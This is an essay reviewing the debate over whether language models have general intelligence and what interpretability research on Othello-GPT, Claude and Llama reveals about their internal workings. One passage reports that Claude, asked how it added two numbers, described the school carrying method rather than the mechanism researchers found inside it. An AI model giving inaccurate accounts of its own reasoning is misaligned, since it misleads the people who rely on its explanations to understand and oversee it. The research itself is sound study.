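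Quattrociocchi and colleagues add an economic argument. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise overall productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. They also cite evidence that only a minority of firms report economically meaningful returns from AI, which they find hard to reconcile with claims of general intelligence. But returns and productivity also depend on costs, laws and how quickly firms reorganise, so a company could gain little for years even from hiring a brilliant graduate.

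### Systems built to imitate

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) replies to Chen and colleagues. Its central point is that developers train language models to produce text like ours, whereas a mathematician may solve equations without trying to look intelligent. In Salvaggio's view, the AI industry now forges the signals of thought that researchers once looked for. He calls it circular reasoning "to use the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system". He argues that we should say a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, because saying that it knows the law requires a further inference.

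The charge of circularity fits tests that look for signs of an ability much better than tests that measure the performance we want. A forger makes banknotes to match the features that shopkeepers check, so passing those checks is poor evidence that a note is real. Similarly, a model trained to sound thoughtful can do so without being thoughtful. But engineers build aeroplanes to fly and can still judge them by whether they fly, because flying is what we want from an aeroplane. Solving a new problem correctly is closer to this case, since it is a performance we want from the model.

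Salvaggio partly accepts this distinction. He writes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. Since he grants this for programming, he needs a reason not to grant it for other work with checkable results, such as proofs or engineering calculations. His objection is much stronger for essays, advice and conversation, where the usual test is whether a reader finds the result convincing.

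He also overstates developers' aims when he describes a language model as designed for "the explicit task of deceiving functionalists". By functionalism he means the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers more often use the word for a theory that defines mental states by their causes and effects, including their effects on one another, so internal processes matter too. Developers reward models for correct sums and working code as well as for agreeable prose. And GPT-4.5 was not especially good at passing for human until Jones and Bergen gave it a detailed character to play.

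If the word "circular" is dropped, Salvaggio's point is close to Maudlin's about imitation fruit. Training on human text makes human-sounding answers more likely even if there is no general ability behind them, which lowers the likelihood ratio of such answers as evidence for that ability. How much it lowers the ratio depends on the task, and testers can choose tasks where fluent imitation helps little.

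### In defence of attributing minds

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the boldest position in this debate, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers our question when we ask it for the capital of France. Because understanding a question normally goes with having beliefs, and answering it with having aims, they infer that ChatGPT has a whole network of mental states. They insist that the argument does not presuppose functionalism.

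Cappelen and Dever also identify two bad sceptical arguments. One moves from "language models predict text" to "language models *just* predict text", which is like moving from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" to "Michael Jordan is just a basketball player". Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. To justify the "just", a sceptic would have to show that text prediction fully explains everything the models do, without mentioning understanding. Cappelen and Dever think nobody knows how to show this for models or for brains.

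They call the other mistake the performance–existence fallacy, the belief that poor performance is evidence that a system has no mental capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and invent things, and adults remember events that never happened, but we don't conclude that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect recall might make this mistake about us if they noticed that we can't remember what we did 742 days ago.

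Both points are sound warnings, but the second is too sweeping as a rule. A pattern of mistakes can still be strong evidence that a system lacks a *particular* ability, which is how we learn that a toddler can't yet read.

Cappelen and Dever's starting point, that we can observe understanding in ChatGPT, is also the weakest part of their argument if it is meant to persuade a sceptic. A sceptic will accept that ChatGPT printed "Paris" but deny having observed any understanding. Cappelen and Dever anticipate the objection that this begs the question, and they defend relying on such observations at length. We normally perceive understanding in people without inferring it. But that habit developed among people, and it also led users of ELIZA to confide in a keyword program. For models, the observation needs support from further tests, and those tests then provide most of the evidence.

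### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Many arguments about models' outputs fail to separate three claims. The first is that a model is intelligent, in the sense that it can solve many kinds of problem well. The second is that it understands, so that its words mean something to it. The third is that it is conscious, meaning there is something it feels like to be the model. A sound objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

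The best-known argument about understanding is the Chinese room, from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who reads no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to send back replies that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Since he understands none of the Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Even if he is right, the room still gives good answers to hard questions, so his argument doesn't count against the claim that a system has general intelligence in the sense of broad, deep competence. It counts against that claim only if the definition of intelligence includes understanding, as it does when Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason.

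Chen and colleagues treat part of understanding as a matter of competence too. They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's argument, which they don't address. They don't need to address it to argue that models have general intelligence, but they would need to if they wanted to claim that models understand in Searle's sense.

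Some of Salvaggio's examples are about experience. He asks how a model could behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back, and doubts that it can be truly present for a lonely person. These are good reasons not to let a model write testimony or replace a friend. But they don't show that a model can't analyse the law on police violence, which a judge can do without ever having been beaten.

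Maudlin's argument and the news-site study both bear on intelligence itself. Maudlin's argument gives a reason to demand more evidence of a model's competence than of a person's, and the study describes a weakness in judgement that should lead to worse decisions. Block's table bears on intelligence only if the word means thought rather than competence alone, since his machine is fully competent in conversation.

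Defenders of models disagree in the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that Cappelen and Dever's position is neutral about consciousness. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that the right relations between inputs and outputs are enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever the structure inside. He must either accept that Block's lookup table is intelligent, which Block found absurd, or explain why the table doesn't qualify.

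Outputs are much weaker evidence of consciousness than of intelligence. A model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain will describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any, so the description is almost no evidence that it does. But a model that can't do mathematics won't produce a long, correct proof of an open problem, however many proofs it was trained on, so such a proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability.

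## What looking inside the model adds

Block's lookup machine is an extreme example of how very different processes can produce the same output. Evidence about the process should therefore help us judge how strongly a good answer indicates intelligence. Such evidence is hard to get for people, but anyone who has a language model's files can record every number the model computes and change any of them while it runs. Working out what those numbers represent is harder.

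### Reading information from activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. These lists are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the numbers set during training, which stay fixed afterwards.

Internal probing tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, saves the activations from one layer and labels each sentence "past" or "not past". She then trains a classifier, a small separate program, to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on new sentences. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain information about tense.

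The main weakness of this method is that the classifier may detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can change the activations so that the classifier outputs "not past", let the model continue from there, and check whether the model's output changes to match.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example of information that is present in a model but not used for a particular task. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in its activations, whatever they asked it to do. They then replaced that encoding with one of "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when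 asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have been getting the language from elsewhere in its activations, which internal probing alone would not have revealed.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position.

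Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network has the same basic design as a language model, but its only "words" are the 60 squares where a player can move. It received each game as a list of these words, without the rules, a picture of the board or any hint that C4 is next to C5. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

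Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but the team still checked for memorisation. Black has four possible opening moves, and the team trained another copy of the network without the games that began with one particular move. That copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained classifiers to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A simple classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A more flexible one got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The flexible classifier could have worked out the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations, but the same kind of classifier got about 26 per cent wrong when trained on a network with random weights, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

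Finally, the researchers chose a square, adjusted the activations until the classifier read a different state there, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Later layers partly undid the change, so they repeated it layer by layer. In 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edit created a position that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors. These impossible positions are the best evidence because no game in the training data could have contained them, so the network must have learned a way to work out the legal moves from a position.

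### What carries over to large models

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next symbol can form an internal model of the situation the symbols describe, which some critics of language models had doubted. But Othello-GPT can only play legal moves, so having an internal model is not in itself a sign of general intelligence.

A board is also much easier to look for than whatever a language model might encode about a contract or a conversation. Each square has three possible states, and a simple program can work out the right one. Nobody has a comparable list of states for ordinary text. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and report that all of them learned the board layout. But they first trained the models on Othello moves, so their study extends the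 result to other models but not to other subjects.

Even for Othello, a classifier may miss information that the network contains if researchers look for it in the wrong form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the network that Li and colleagues had trained. As Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the results depended on whether the classifier labelled discs as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's.

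### From Dallas to Austin

In a large model, a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes its activity hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how Claude reached an answer, then tested them by changing activations in the original model.

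In one example, the team asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have worked this out by first identifying the state as Texas, or remembered it from a similar sentence. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain that answer. But the team also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

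The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as shared between languages, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in each language. This is hard to explain if Claude has a separate set of tricks for every language. However, the edit required six times the features' normal strength, so it may have pushed Claude into a state it never reaches by itself.

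Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one word at a time, but in about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined, it had candidate rhymes active before it began the line that would end with one of them. When they inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with it 70 per cent of the time. These results count against Bubeck's 2023 explanation that GPT-4 could not plan because it produced one word at a time. GPT-4 may still have been bad at planning, but that can't be the whole reason.

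Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say they chose their examples from these successes, and they call them existence proofs. As with the Microsoft study's successes, we can't tell from these examples how common such mechanisms are.

### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that many different tasks might share. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 texts, to say that word now or later. They could then list, at any point, the words the model was ready to use, including words it never wrote.

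When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

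Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then computed the number of legs. If the pattern for "ant" only contained a trace of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

The same replacement can also affect several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers differently, or the method doesn't capture how it represents them.

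Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace", a limited store of information that some neuroscientists believe many specialised processes in the brain can use. When they suppressed the most active patterns throughout the middle layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost every two-step question wrong and became worse than Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. But it did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A high score on such an exam may therefore be weak evidence that a model can combine information in new ways.

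A shared workspace is evidence against the view that a model is a collection of isolated tricks. It is weaker evidence for a single general ability, because specialized parts can share information without sharing skills, just as doctors in different specialties can use the same patient records.

The researchers work for Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations. The team did discuss the work with Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and says that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

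### Arithmetic by partial rules

Other studies have found something more like a collection of tricks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any working. They replaced some of a model's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much this changed the answer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce most of the right answers.

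Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Many rules each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind. They conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

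This is still quite different from a table of answers. About half a million additions of two whole numbers have a total of 1,000 or less, and the researchers examined 3,200 neurons for each operation. That is far too few for every addition to have its own neuron, so each rule must help with many additions.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates that the total is near 92 and separately works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which is not the method the researchers found. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to journals, where Claude can predict the year by adding the volume number to the year the journal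 began. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

A rule can therefore be partial and still useful in many settings. The school method also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with ten-digit numbers. If a model has only rules like that, testers should see its answers go wrong as the numbers get longer, unless it can write out its working or use a calculator.

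### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has only Kepler's kind of knowledge or also Newton's.

Researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict orbits in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that already relied on something like Newton's law should have learned to predict forces easily. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

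Vafa and colleagues studied how a network adapts to a new task instead of examining its activations, because classifiers may be able to read several different encodings from the same activations without showing which one the network uses. In their Othello experiments, networks learning a new task tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as alike, even when the boards differed. A network may therefore encode the board well enough to choose legal moves but not build on that encoding when it learns something else.

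The orbit study shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. But the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so the network could predict the orbits from geometric patterns like Kepler's, with little need to learn about forces. A harder test would use planets heavy enough to disturb one another's orbits. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), it remained unclear why the network failed to learn the law. The network was also small and built for one purpose, like Othello-GPT, so dismissing the Othello result on those grounds would require dismissing this one too.

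### Why internal evidence needs a theory

Sceptics can reply that even a complete account of a model's workings would not settle whether it has general intelligence, because there is no agreed internal sign of general intelligence in models. There is none in brains either, since psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor.

Interpreting an internal finding therefore requires a theory of general intelligence. A shared workspace is evidence of general intelligence only if general intelligence depends on having one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that not all neuroscientists accept the workspace theory. They also point out that the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, while a language model's signals pass through its layers in one direction for each word. Partial rules count against general intelligence only if it requires compact, orderly methods. If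 Thomson was right that people's test scores reflect many small abilities, human intelligence may not meet that requirement.

Under Morris and colleagues' definition, findings about a model's internals don't directly affect the judgment of its general intelligence, though they may help predict where it will fail. Chollet's definition takes into account a model's training and built-in knowledge, which its activations don't record.

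The sceptical reply is right about general intelligence, but looking inside a system can answer narrower questions without a theory of intelligence. In the late eighteenth century, audiences watched a machine called the Mechanical Turk play chess. Anyone who opened the right door would have seen that a person inside was choosing the moves.

### Testing one explanation at a time

Internal evidence can already rule out some explanations of particular successes. Suppose that replacing Texas with California inside Claude produces "Sacramento" 70 per cent of the time if Claude works out the state first, and 2 per cent of the time if it only recites a sentence about Dallas. With these invented figures, the answer "Sacramento" would favour working out the state over pure recitation by a likelihood ratio of 35. It would not count against Claude having a narrow skill for finding state capitals, because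 that skill would produce the same result.

The same methods could help explain failures on altered tasks. When a flower was in plain view on a suitcase, Claude still predicted that Adu would look for it on the chest where he had left it. Researchers with access to the model could check whether its activations encoded that Adu could see the flower. If the activations did, Claude had the relevant information and failed to use it. If the researchers didn't find this information in any form they tested for, Claude probably never worked out what Adu could see.

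So far, these methods work best on short prompts with answers of a word or two. Researchers can explain only about a quarter of the short prompts they try, so they can't yet trace how a model found something as long as the Navier–Stokes proof and still have to judge mainly from the output.
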